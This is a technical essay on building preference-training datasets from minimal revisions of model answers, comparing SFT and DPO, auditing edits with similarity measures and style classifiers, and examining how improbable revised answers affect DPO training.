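If a user leaves an answer unedited, supervised training can treat it as endorsed, and a method that penalizes edits gives it a penalty of zero. It teaches nothing as a preference pair, because the two texts are identical.

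The analysis gives a reason to prefer one treatment to another. Let $\pi_\star$ be the ideal model for this user, $\pi$ the current one, and $q \circ \pi$ the distribution of texts that results when the user edits the current model's answers. Suppose that, whatever answer they get, users turn it into the ideal answer with probability at least $\gamma$. Under a further assumption described below, Misra and colleagues show that

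$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi_\star \rVert_{\text{TV}} \le (1-\gamma)\,\lVert \pi - \pi_\star \rVert_{\text{TV}},$$

where the total variation distance $\lVert\cdot\rVert_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to any set of answers. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, a round of edits closes at least a fifth of the distance to the ideal. A model trained by SFT can at best copy the edited texts, so it may be left with up to four fifths of the distance however many edits it sees. SFT therefore suits users who fix everything at once.

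The bound for DPO has no such remainder, because a preference shows which direction is better and the model can go further than the user did. The bound assumes that the data cover the relevant range of answers. Like the bound for SFT, it also assumes that users edit $y$ into $y'$ more often than the reverse in exact proportion to how much more probable $y'$ is than $y$ under the ideal model. Real users may not be that consistent. The cost approach works best when the cost is simple to predict, but the version that Misra and colleagues analyse was too hard to compute, and they didn't run it.

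Their experiments used simulated users. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote summaries and emails, and another language model, Qwen 3 32B, edited them to fit hidden preferences such as a question-and-answer format. A "strong" user applied all the preferences at once, while a "weak" user applied only a few at a time. After training on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, each model was tested on 200 new tasks with the strong user. The table gives the average number of edits per token of answer, so lower is better.

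| Training | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

DPO beat SFT after training on weak users, as the analysis predicts. This result is shaky for summaries, because SFT's score varied a lot between runs and the order reversed (0.77 for SFT against 0.78 for DPO) when a different language model played the user at test time. DPO's advantage held up for emails.

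DPO did worse than no training when the data was strong users' summaries. Models trained with DPO, alone or with SFT, also tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of tokens, and Misra and colleagues had to trim the repetitions. The last row is their preferred method, which keeps all the trained models and gradually favours whichever gets the fewest edits. Across the four settings, it was at most 0.159 behind the best method, practically the same as the 0.161 for adding the losses.

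None of this quite tests minimal revision. The strong user made nearly one edit per token of the untrained model's summaries, which amounts to rewriting them. Turning a paragraph into questions and answers also keeps little of the original text. The weak user is closer to someone who makes a small change and moves on, but is still simulated.

Real edits also mix corrections with information only the user has. A user who changes "next week" to "Thursday at 3" in an email has improved the email, but the model could not have known the time. A pair made from that edit encourages the model to make up appointments. A developer can avoid some of this by dropping edits that add names, dates or figures absent from the context.

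### Instructing and auditing editors

Human correction works well for errors that an editor can check against a reference and fix without changing the rest of the answer, such as those in image descriptions, document summaries, tool calls and short factual answers. It works much less well for a badly organised argument, which has to be rewritten. Answers in which most sentences are wrong also need rewriting and are better left out of the dataset.

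Suppose a photo shows one bicycle against a green door and a cat asleep beside it.

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Model's answer | Two bicycles lean against a green door. A dog sleeps beside them, and a basket of flowers hangs above. |
| Minimal correction | One bicycle leans against a green door. A cat sleeps beside it. |
| Over-edited | A single bicycle rests against a weathered green door, with a cat curled up peacefully beside it. |

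The correction fixes the number and the animal, deletes the basket, and changes "lean" and "them" to match. The over-edited version is just as accurate, but it would also teach the model to write "weathered" and "peacefully". Yu and colleagues summarise their instruction in one sentence, so the advice below is based on how preference training works, not on a trial of different wordings.

1. Mark each false segment and name the type of error before changing anything.
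2. Replace it with the shortest text that makes the statement true, in the answer's own style.
3. Follow the change through the rest of the answer, so that a corrected number doesn't contradict a later sentence.
4. Leave clumsy but true sentences alone, and don't add facts that the question didn't ask for.
5. If nothing is false, say so and return the answer unchanged.

Models often hallucinate objects, and deleting them shortens the answer. The minimal correction above has 12 words, while the original has 19. If most corrections shorten the answer, DPO may teach the model to be brief as well as accurate, which would bring back the problem of saying less. When something real is in the same spot, such as a lamp above the door, an editor can name it instead of the basket.

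To audit the revisions, a second person should see a random sample of originals and corrections together with the image or document. That person should classify each change as a correction, rewording or embellishment, and look for errors the editor missed. Long and colleagues checked their image annotations with a method that could be reused here. For each of the 160 object types, they examined 30 random cases. If they found a mistake, they refined the instructions, redid the annotation and drew 30 new cases, repeating this until a sample contained no mistakes.

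If a sample of 30 contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Repeating the audit until a sample passes weakens the evidence further, because a process with a 5 percent error rate passes any one check about a fifth of the time. Ruling out an error rate above 2 percent at that confidence takes about 150 cases with no errors. Audit results should also go to the editors, as Meta did when it gave its annotators "systematic, actionable feedback."

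### Labour compared with ranking

Careful ranking takes more labour than a single click. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large public set of human comparisons, three to five people judged each pair independently. Its developers then kept the three judgments that agreed most closely and dropped any pair for which someone had found neither answer valid. Corrections can't be combined this way because two editors may fix the same error in different words, so their quality depends more on the audit.

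Yu and colleagues report no annotation times, but a rough model shows where the costs lie. Let $c$ be the minutes needed to check one answer's claims, $m$ the number of errors and $w$ the minutes needed to fix each one. An editor spends $c + mw$, and a person ranking two answers spends $2c$ if they check both. Correcting therefore takes less time than a single careful ranking whenever

$$mw < c.$$

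An editor needs about 3.3 minutes per answer, assuming 2.65 errors, as in the image data, half a minute to fix each one and two minutes of checking. One ranking takes 4 minutes, and three independent rankings take 12. If a second person checks every corrected answer, the total for editing rises to about 5.3 minutes.

Editing compares less favorably with ranking for other kinds of work. Someone ranking answers can stop early if one is plainly bad, and can judge tone or overall helpfulness without checking every claim. An editor has to find every error, and if a fix means redoing a calculation or restructuring a page, $w$ may be ten minutes instead of half a minute.

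## Checking that the two answers differ only where they should

Tens of thousands of revised pairs are too many to read, so the usual first check is to measure how similar the two answers in each pair are. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used two measures. Token-level Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both answers, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Character-level Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one answer into the other. A minimal edit should have a high similarity and a low distance.

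Both are easy to work out for a sentence like the one GPT-4-turbo corrected in the Paris example:

- Original: "Two of the restaurants are in Paris."
- Revision: "Three of the restaurants are in Paris."

If we treat each word as a token and ignore the full stop, the sentences share six of the eight different words that appear in them, so the Jaccard similarity is 6/8, or 75 percent. Turning "Two" into "Three" takes four changes (w becomes h, o becomes r, and two e's are added), so the Levenshtein distance is 4.

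In an answer with 200 distinct words, the same correction would give a similarity of 199/201, about 99 percent, and the distance would still be 4. Jaccard similarity also ignores word order, so "Rome beat Carthage" and "Carthage beat Rome" score 100 percent.

### How close the CLAIR pairs are

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues computed both averages for their four datasets. The last column converts the similarities into a form that is easier to read. If two answers have the same number of distinct tokens and similarity $J$, each shares a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of its distinct tokens with the other.

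| Pairs | Jaccard similarity (%) | Levenshtein distance (characters) | Tokens shared with the other answer (%, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision (CLAIR) | 43.11 | 1108 | 60 |
| Two samples from the target model | 39.06 | 1258 | 56 |
| Two answers from other models | 18.05 | 1203 | 31 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24.35 | 1607 | 39 |

They conclude that CLAIR has the best contrast "by a wide margin". For similarity, that is fair when CLAIR is compared with Stronger Preferred or with other models' answers, but its lead over two samples from the target model is only 4 points of similarity and 150 characters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote those two answers separately, and they were almost as alike as an answer and its supposedly minimal revision.

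The changes are also large in absolute terms. GPT-4-turbo changed an average of 1,108 characters, or roughly 180 words at about six characters per word including the space, while the restaurant correction takes four characters. An average that large amounts to rewriting, but it could hide a mixture of tiny edits and complete rewrites, so a builder should plot the whole distribution.

Much smaller edits are possible. *VaPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) worked in the opposite direction, starting from correct answers to questions about images and having GPT-4o insert an error. The resulting pairs differ by an average of 6 words, measured as word-level Levenshtein distance, compared with 30 to 97 for four earlier datasets. Short answers help keep the edits small, as did prompts that named the kind of error to insert. More general prompts often led to irrelevant changes or extra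 words. When the open model Qwen3-32B made the edits instead of GPT-4o, the average was 10 words.

Neither measure shows whether the remaining differences consistently reflect the reviser's habits, as they can when the preferred answer always comes from the same source. If 40 percent of the tokens differ, those differences could easily include a consistent style.

### How length distorts the distance

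The Levenshtein distance between two texts is at most the length of the longer one. Completely rewriting a 200-character answer gives a distance of at most 200 if the new version is the same length or shorter, but changing a tenth of a 3,000-character answer can give 300. The raw distance can therefore be larger for a small edit to a long answer than for a complete rewrite of a short one.

In the table, answers from other models have less than half the token similarity of two samples from the target model, yet their edit distance is slightly lower, perhaps because they are shorter. Longer winning answers may account for some of Stronger Preferred's edit distance of 1,607 characters.

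The usual fix is to divide by the length of the longer text:

$$\frac{\text{lev}(a,b)}{\max(\text{len}(a),\,\text{len}(b))}.$$

The result is roughly the share of the text that changed. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) used it to measure how much people had to edit test items written by a model. About a fifth of the accepted items needed changes to less than 10 percent of the text, and more than half needed changes to 30 percent or more. The CLAIR table doesn't include answer lengths, so the equivalent figure depends on a guess. Revision changed about 55 percent of the text if the longer answer in each pair averages 2,000 characters, and about 74 percent if it averages 1,500.

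### What overlap cannot show

Suppose a model writes "Yeast gives off oxygen" and a reviser changes "oxygen" to "nitrogen". The Jaccard similarity between the two sentences is 3/5, or 60 percent. The correct revision, "carbon dioxide", adds two new words and scores 50 percent, so the wrong revision scores higher.

Huang and Goyal tried to separate wanted from unwanted differences by dividing one kind of measure by another:

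$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}.$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the winning answer's lead according to a reward model, $e_\Delta$ is the token-level edit distance, and $p_\Delta$ is the gap between the log-probabilities that the starting model gives the two answers. A high ratio means a lot of improvement for little change. Across the trained models, the ratio correlated at 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, compared with −0.51 for edit distance alone and 0.43 for the reward margin alone. Distance is therefore informative, but only modestly. The formula doesn't normalise for length, so it would tend to favour pairs of short answers, and it depends on how the reward model scores answers.

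Tone is harder to measure. A reviser that makes every answer slightly more formal can do so with a few words per answer. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to look beneath the wording with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. The method subtracts the losing answer's features from the winning answer's and groups the features that change together. It also groups the prompts, so a developer can tell whether a dataset teaches refusal on unsafe requests or on harmless ones. (The CHES similarity score also compares answers through a model's internal representations, but its purpose is to predict trouble in training.)

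### Four checks

A blind comparison catches revisions that made an answer worse. A person, or a model other than the reviser, sees the prompt and the two answers in random order and chooses the better one or "no difference". This is a poor test of whether the edit was minimal, because judges often like rewrites. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three language models judged corrections of ungrammatical sentences. A version of GPT-4o set up to rewrite won 69.6 percent of its comparisons, while one set up for minimal edits won 53.8 percent. When rewrites were compared directly with minimal edits, the score was much closer, at 601 to 560. The three judges agreed unanimously on only 59.9 percent of the 8,093 candidate pairs, so a single verdict on a close pair is weak evidence.

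**The changed facts.** After the blind verdict, the checker sees a marked-up comparison and audits the edits as for human corrections, testing every changed statement against a source. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RePair*, offer a good template from image search, where they edit wrongly retrieved captions and images to match the query. Human annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about each of 800 edited pairs:

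1. Was the original really wrong?
2. Is the edited version right?
3. Did the rest of the original survive?
4. Does the edit change only what caused the failure?
5. Do the two versions make a valid contrast?

Overall, 92.5 percent passed the last question. Of the 400 text edits, 18 failed. In 14 of those, the edit hadn't fully fixed the mismatch, and in the other 4 the original was arguably right. In none had the editor rewritten the rest. Most captions are a sentence long, so longer answers would probably do worse. Liu and colleagues also had a language model screen out originals that weren't wrong. People judged about 90 percent of the cases it let through to be genuine failures, so a model can do the first pass, but it will miss some originals that should have been removed.

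**The distribution of length changes.** Record the signed change for every pair in the dataset, because an average can mislead. In *VaPR*, the winning answer is longer in 21 percent of pairs, by an average of 10 tokens, and the losing answer is longer in 79 percent, by an average of 1. The winning answers are therefore longer on average by about 1.3 tokens, yet a rule of always picking the shorter answer would be right in up to 79 percent of pairs. (The two shares add up to 100 percent although many edits, such as "six planes" for "four planes", leave the length unchanged, so the larger share may include ties.)

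Length should be compared on the answers alone, because including the conversation they share makes the percentage gap smaller. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports an average of 956 characters for the preferred texts in Anthropic's public preference dataset and 940 for the rejected ones, a gap of 1.7 percent, but those texts include the earlier turns of each conversation. Park and colleagues' gap of about four tokens, or 5 percent, is probably the same difference measured on the final answers alone.

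**A classifier for the reviser's style.** Choose surface features that say nothing about the facts, such as the numbers of words, sentences, list items, bold phrases, exclamation marks, hedges and closing summaries. Write $\phi(y)$ for the list of their values in answer $y$. Shuffle the two answers in each pair and fit the weights $w$ in

$$P(y_1 \text{ is the revision}) = \sigma\big(w^{\top}(\phi(y_1) - \phi(y_2))\big).$$

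The classifier can then be tested on pairs left out of the fitting. It has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model but uses only surface features, so its accuracy on these pairs estimates how much of the label DPO could learn without learning any facts. An accuracy of 50 percent means that these features don't reveal which answer was revised. The classifier needs to compare the two answers in each pair because length varies far more between prompts than within a pair. A classifier given one answer at a time could easily miss that the reviser tends to add a sentence.

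Very simple features can be enough to predict, more often than not, whether an answer is correct. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a classifier that never read the question used six features covering negation, hedging and length to separate correct from incorrect answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with 68.9 percent accuracy. Removing the count of negations lowered accuracy to 62.5 percent, while removing any other single feature lowered it by less than a percentage point.

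In the same project, removing the leakiest pairs lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends accepting new datasets only if they pass a test of this kind. Its own answers, graded from cold to warm, had a similar leak, with the warmest longer than the coldest in 79.5 percent of cases.

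A low score rules out differences only in the features on the list. *UNMASK* (2026) tested 95 candidate patterns on one set of preferred and rejected answers and found none that were significant, but this could mean either that the set was clean or that the patterns were too crude. In another set, built to be neutral on length, answers much longer than their prompts still had twice the odds of being rejected. A high score may partly reflect legitimate corrections, because correcting hallucinations often shortens answers.

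A short pilot training run can also hint at whether the two answers differ in unintended ways. Wadhawan and colleagues tracked the share of pairs in which the winning answer had the higher implicit reward. With an older dataset whose answers differed more in style and length, this share quickly reached 100 percent, and they suspect the model was using those differences. The share rose gradually on their own pairs and stayed near 50 percent on a third dataset, where about a fifth of the pairs were duplicates. A builder should delete duplicates first.

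### A worked audit of 200 pairs

Suppose a builder has 20,000 revised pairs of short factual answers and draws 200 at random (these figures are invented). One person judges them blind, and another then checks the facts.

| What the fact check found | Pairs | Blind verdict: revision better | No difference | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault fixed, nothing else changed | 112 | 98 | 12 | 2 |
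| Fault fixed, with rewording or embellishment | 38 | 33 | 3 | 2 |
| No fault in the original, only rewording | 26 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| Fault still there | 14 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| New error added | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 157 | 30 | 13 |

The blind judge preferred the revision in 157 of the 200 pairs (78.5 percent), but only 112 pairs (56 percent) are clean corrections. When the revision had added an error, the judge still preferred it half the time.

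The builder runs the other two checks on all 20,000 pairs. The revision is longer in 58 percent of them, the same length in 8 percent and shorter in 34 percent. The style classifier identifies the revision in 66 percent of 4,000 held-out pairs. Its accuracy is 65 percent without the word-count feature and 62 percent without the feature for closing summaries, which the reviser tends to add.

The 10 new errors should stop the build. They suggest that the full dataset has about 1,000 bad pairs, in which the winning answer contains a false statement that the losing answer doesn't. Since the shared text cancels in the DPO gradient, that statement may be most of what the model learns from the pair. Deleting the bad pairs would require checking every revision to find the other 990 or so. A reasonable limit is four new errors in 200, which gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 5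 percent.

The classifier's 66 percent accuracy should also stop the build. With 4,000 test pairs the standard error is under one point, so chance can't explain the result. A habit spread over the whole dataset is also the kind of one-sided difference that DPO exaggerates. A limit of 60 percent would be sensible unless the leading feature reflects real corrections, though both limits are judgement calls. The fix is to forbid closing summaries in the reviser's instructions and redo the revisions.

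The other problems call for filtering. Revising only answers that fail a test, as *SPaR* does, would remove most of the 26 needless rewordings. In the 14 pairs where the fault remains, both answers contain the same mistake, so the model would learn only from whatever else the reviser changed. Dropping these pairs is enough, although a much higher count would mean that the reviser isn't strong enough for these questions. The 38 corrections that include extra changes matter mainly if those changes are similar across pairs, which the classifier tests.

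After the fixes, the builder should draw 200 new pairs, because rechecking the old ones would show only that the known mistakes are gone.

If the two answers still differ in style, adding pairs labeled as ties to the training data may help. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on edits that each targeted one quality, such as factual accuracy. They acknowledge that such an edit can shift other traits, for example when a clearer answer also becomes longer. Every version of their training data that included ties produced a more robust reward model than the targeted edits alone. The version that did best on a standard benchmark created ties by matching existing pairs of answers with unrelated questions, so that neither answer was good.

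Another option is to run the losing answer through the reviser as well, with an instruction to keep its faults. *RATE* (2024) similarly uses rewrites of rewrites to keep a rewriter's quirks from distorting its measurements of reward models. Both answers would then carry the reviser's habits, but the losing answer would no longer be the target model's own text.

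## When the revised answer is text the model would not write

Similarity and edit distance compare the two answers only with each other, so a revision can score well on both and still be text that the target model would almost never produce. The losing answer is normally quite probable under the target model because the model wrote it. Someone else chose the new words in the winning answer, often because the model had chosen wrong ones.

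A few such words are enough to make an answer improbable, because token probabilities multiply. Suppose the target model writes a 200-token answer with an average log-probability of −0.2 per token, or a probability of about 82 percent each. A reviser replaces three tokens with ones that the model gives a probability of one in 100,000 each, and the other 197 tokens keep their probabilities.

| | 197 shared tokens | 3 tokens at the edit | Whole answer |
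|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −39.4 | −0.6 | −40.0 |
| Revision | −39.4 | −34.5 | −73.9 |

The three new tokens account for nearly half of the revision's total log-probability. The revision is about 500 trillion times less probable than the original, although 98.5 percent of the tokens are the same. In a real answer, the probabilities of the shared tokens after the edit would also change, since the model predicts each token from everything before it.

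### Probable losers and improbable winners

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked these likelihoods on 100 held-out pairs from each of their four datasets. Both answers were likely in the on-policy judge pairs and unlikely in the off-policy judge pairs. The CLAIR and Stronger Preferred pairs each combined a likely losing answer with an unlikely winning one, so by this measure GPT-4-turbo's revisions resembled the answers it wrote from scratch. CLAIR and Stronger Preferred also produced very similar likelihood curves during training but very different benchmark scores, so the gap in likelihood can't be the only thing that determines how useful a pair is for training.

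DPO doesn't require the winning answer to become more probable than the losing one, because the implicit reward measures only how much each answer's probability has changed since training began. After training on CLAIR pairs, the held-out winning answers had higher implicit rewards than the losing answers, as intended, but the losing answers were still more probable.

In the 200-token example, suppose training makes the winning answer $e^{10}$ times more probable and the losing answer $e^{10}$ times less probable. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the pair then has little further influence on training. But training has closed only 20 of the original 33.9 gap in log-probability, so the losing answer is still about a million times more probable than the winning one.

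How much this matters depends on which words the model is unlikely to write. If they are the correction itself, such as "carbon dioxide" in place of "oxygen", the trained model will usually keep writing "oxygen". If they are an embellishment by the reviser, such as a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, the model merely fails to learn it, which is good. The likelihood of the whole answer mixes the two cases. A dataset builder can separate them by running the target model over each revision once and recording the probability of every inserted token.

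### Revising image descriptions sentence by sentence

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that the improbability of corrected answers is the main thing holding such pairs back. They worked with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. In their view the human corrections of Yu and colleagues have the same weakness as corrections by GPT-4V, since neither reviser writes what the target model would write. Their own method, OPA-DPO (for "on-policy alignment"), has five steps:

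1. Sample an answer from LLaVA for each of 4,800 images and prompts, drawing only on its more probable tokens, so that the mistakes are ones it tends to make.
2. Give GPT-4V the image, the prompt, the answer and a reference answer from an existing dataset. The instructions warn that the reference may be wrong and tell GPT-4V to treat the image as the primary evidence.
3. Have GPT-4V copy each sentence, score its accuracy from 1 to 4, name the type of error, and rewrite the sentence with as few changes as possible. If essential information is missing, GPT-4V can add it in a separate field.
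4. Run SFT on the revised answers and the reference answers for two epochs. Yang and colleagues use LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights.
5. Start preference training from the fine-tuned model, which also replaces the original model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Copying each sentence before judging it keeps the original and the revision aligned, but it can make the reviser overlook the rest of the answer. In one printed example, LLaVA described a living room with a potted plant and, in the next sentence, a vase. GPT-4V changed the plant to a vase of flowers on the mantel, and changed the vase to "a vase with flowers". GPT-4V's own description of the image mentions only one such vase, but the revised answer seems to contain two. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V's feedback contains hallucinations.

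The preference loss has three parts. The first trains the model to prefer both the revised answer and the reference answer to LLaVA's original. The reference answer is written independently, so half of these pairs are closer to Stronger Preferred pairs than to revised ones. The second trains the model to prefer a correct answer given the true image over the same answer given an image with 30 percent of its pixels masked, so that the model attends to the image. The third keeps the probability of the winning answers from falling.

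Yang and colleagues also weight each sentence by its accuracy score, following Yu and colleagues, to concentrate training on the mistakes. But the weights they print are higher for accurate sentences, with 2.5 for a sentence with no error and 1.0 for one that is totally wrong. Leaving out these weights, together with similar ones for the image term, changed the results only slightly.

### Would the reference model hold DPO back?

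The explanation that Yang and colleagues offer starts from the goal that DPO shares with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term, the reverse KL divergence, penalizes moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gives an answer a probability close to zero and the trained model gives it an appreciable one, the logarithm of their ratio becomes very large. The penalty becomes infinite as the starting model's probability approaches zero, and Yang and colleagues conclude that a model trained on this objective can never learn such an answer.

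Most revisions are far from this limit, because language models give every token some probability and the penalty grows only logarithmically as that probability shrinks. For the 200-token example, a model that gave the revision half the time would incur a KL term of about 37, compared with about 20 for a model that gave the original half the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalties are 3.7 and 2.0 units of reward, so a large enough reward could still outweigh the revision's larger penalty. The argument's definition of on-policy text, a probability above some small fixed threshold, is also awkward because nearly every long answer has a tiny probability, including the ones the model writes itself.

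The factor $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_l) - r_\theta(x,y_w))$ in the DPO gradient shrinks from 0.5 as the margin grows, and the margin can grow a lot while the inserted tokens are still improbable. If the probability of each of three inserted tokens rises from one in 100,000 to one in 100 while the losing answer's probability stays the same, the winning answer's implicit reward rises to about 2.1 and the factor drops to 0.11. Training on that pair has then slowed to less than a quarter of its initial strength, although the model would still write each inserted token only once in 100 opportunities.

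This half of the argument is sounder because it doesn't need any probability to be exactly zero. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) adopts a stronger version of the same argument, in which the implicit reward goes to infinity for improbable winning answers. But even an improbable answer's reward starts at zero and grows only as training raises the answer's probability.

To test the explanation, Yang and colleagues took 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily and measured each answer's average log-probability per token under each model. Plain DPO barely changed the distribution of these averages, while the full method clearly shifted it upward. They also measured the average KL divergence per token between models on the same answers.

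| Movement | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model to plain DPO | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Original model to SFT | 0.276 | 0.174 |
| SFT to SFT followed by DPO | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| Original model to SFT followed by DPO | 0.371 | 0.261 |

As expected, the SFT step accounts for most of the movement. The third row is harder to reconcile with the explanation. If improbable winning answers had limited DPO's effect, DPO should have moved the model further after SFT made those answers probable, but it moved the model slightly less. A simpler explanation may be the learning rate, which started at 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and at 10⁻⁶ for preference training. If plain DPO also used the lower rate, it would have moved the model only a little on any data.

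### Results with and without the SFT step

A small movement can still change behaviour a good deal. For 1,004 image descriptions on AMBER, the table shows the percentage that contained a hallucination and the percentage of the objects in the images that the descriptions mentioned.

| Training | Hallucination, 7B | Objects mentioned, 7B | Hallucination, 13B | Objects mentioned, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
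| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| Preference training only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| SFT only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| SFT, then preference training | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

Adding the SFT step roughly halved the hallucination rate compared with preference training alone. On Object HalBench, another test for invented objects, the step lowered the rate from 23.0 to 13.0 percent for the smaller model and from 32.7 to 16.3 percent for the larger.

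Preference training alone still cut the smaller model's rate by 12.1 points, although it had barely changed the probability of the corrected answers. It probably taught the model to avoid its errors more than to write the corrections, which is consistent with the drop in objects mentioned. SFT alone cut the rate by 11.5 points, and the two together cut it by 23.1, almost exactly the sum. Two separate improvements would produce this result even if SFT did not make preference training more effective. The larger model's results support Yang and colleagues better, since the combined cut of 19.0 points exceeds the sum of the separate cuts, 14.7.

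Their other argument for combining the two steps is that more data hardly improved the model after SFT alone but did improve it after both. With 2,400 examples instead of 4,800, the smaller model's final rate was 15.1 percent.

The trained model is more cautious. SFT made its descriptions cover more objects, but preference training then reduced coverage to below its level before SFT. Yang and colleagues say the omitted details are often peripheral, but in one of their examples the final description of a man looking at his phone leaves out the phone. Without the masked-image term, about one in six descriptions also ended in endless repetition. General helpfulness held steady on LLaVA-Bench, where the smaller model scored 83.0 before training and 83.2 after.

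### How much an improbable winner costs elsewhere

*3D-Properties* (2024) also tested improbable winners paired with probable losers, on competition mathematics. DPO did worse when the winning answers were the dataset's own solutions than when they were the best of eight answers from the target model. But the solutions were written independently of the losing answers, so they differed from them in every way that a Stronger Preferred winner does.

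In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the penalty varies a lot. They built pairs from either the target model's own answers or a stronger model's, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Target model | Source of the stronger answers | Pairs from its own answers | Pairs from the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Qwen2.5-72B | 68.4 | 65.8 |
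| Gemma-2-9B-it | Athene-70B | 68.4 | 57.2 |

The order reversed for a Mistral model that had received little training beyond SFT. This model learned considerably more from the stronger model's answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a model is harmed less by unfamiliar text and benefits more from its quality. Improbable revisions are therefore a greater concern when the target model is already well tuned.

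### Four remedies

Of these remedies, only running SFT on the revisions first has been tested on revised pairs, and that test was on image descriptions. It takes one short training run, and the model also picks up the reviser's habits. The losing answers become outdated, because they came from the model before SFT. LLaVA stopped making a third of its original mistakes after SFT, but the preference step still trained against them.

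SFT on the CLAIR revisions, without preference training, made Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers about 6,100 characters longer on AlpacaEval. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't test SFT followed by DPO. Making a correction more probable also doesn't guarantee that the model will make it. In a pilot in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), a teacher with access to the solution corrected a model's mathematical errors. Training steadily raised the probability of corrections for questions outside the training set, but accuracy didn't reliably improve, and it fell below that of the standard method when the model had to continue from a mistake. The pilot used only 20 to 25 test questions, most of which the model already solved, so this is weak evidence.

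**Restating the correction.** The target model can rewrite the corrected answer in its own words. Wang and colleagues tried this with complete answers from Qwen2.5-72B, and scored how familiar each text was to the target model with a weight taken from *WPO* (2024):

$$w(x,y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\Big).$$

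The denominator is the average probability of a token the model would draw at that position, so the model's own text scores close to 1. Gemma-2's answers scored 0.91, Qwen's 0.54 and the restated ones 0.68, so restating closed a little over a third of the gap between Qwen's answers and Gemma-2's. DPO on the restated answers did no better on AlpacaEval than DPO on Gemma-2's own. Restating adds one generation per answer, and the prompt needs adjusting for each model, because one that suited Gemma-2 could make Llama-3's restatements worse than its unaided answers. In a revised pair, restating can also change every sentence and undo the minimal edit.

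Wang and colleagues did better by having the stronger model write only the first few tokens of each answer and letting the target model write the rest. Those answers scored 0.90 and raised the win rate from 68.4 to 71.9. A similar scheme for revised pairs would keep the original answer up to the mistake, insert the correction and let the target model continue from there. Nobody seems to have tried it, and the continuation could introduce new mistakes.

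A builder can instead resample the target model until it gives a correct answer. *Step-DPO* does this for mathematics. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes the resulting pairs as sharing the same correct opening steps and comparing only the next step, which is correct in one answer and wrong in the other. The contrast stays minimal, and both sides are text the model can produce. *Step-DPO* also reports that self-generated data worked better than data from people or GPT-4, and attributes this to the latter being unlike the model's own text.

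If the model gets the step right with probability $p$, resampling takes $1/p$ attempts on average, which is 20 at 5 percent and 1,000 at 0.1 percent, and each attempt needs checking. Resampling never yields a pair for facts the model doesn't know. *ViDecide* (2026) measures a comparable trade-off in models that solve puzzles by generating video. In one game, corrections from a solver covered 2.8 times as many puzzles as the model's own corrections, but the model solved 84.4 percent of test puzzles after training on its own corrections and 48.2 percent after training on the solver's. In a second game, the rates were 90.8 and 86.9 percent. These models were trained by imitation, not on preference pairs.

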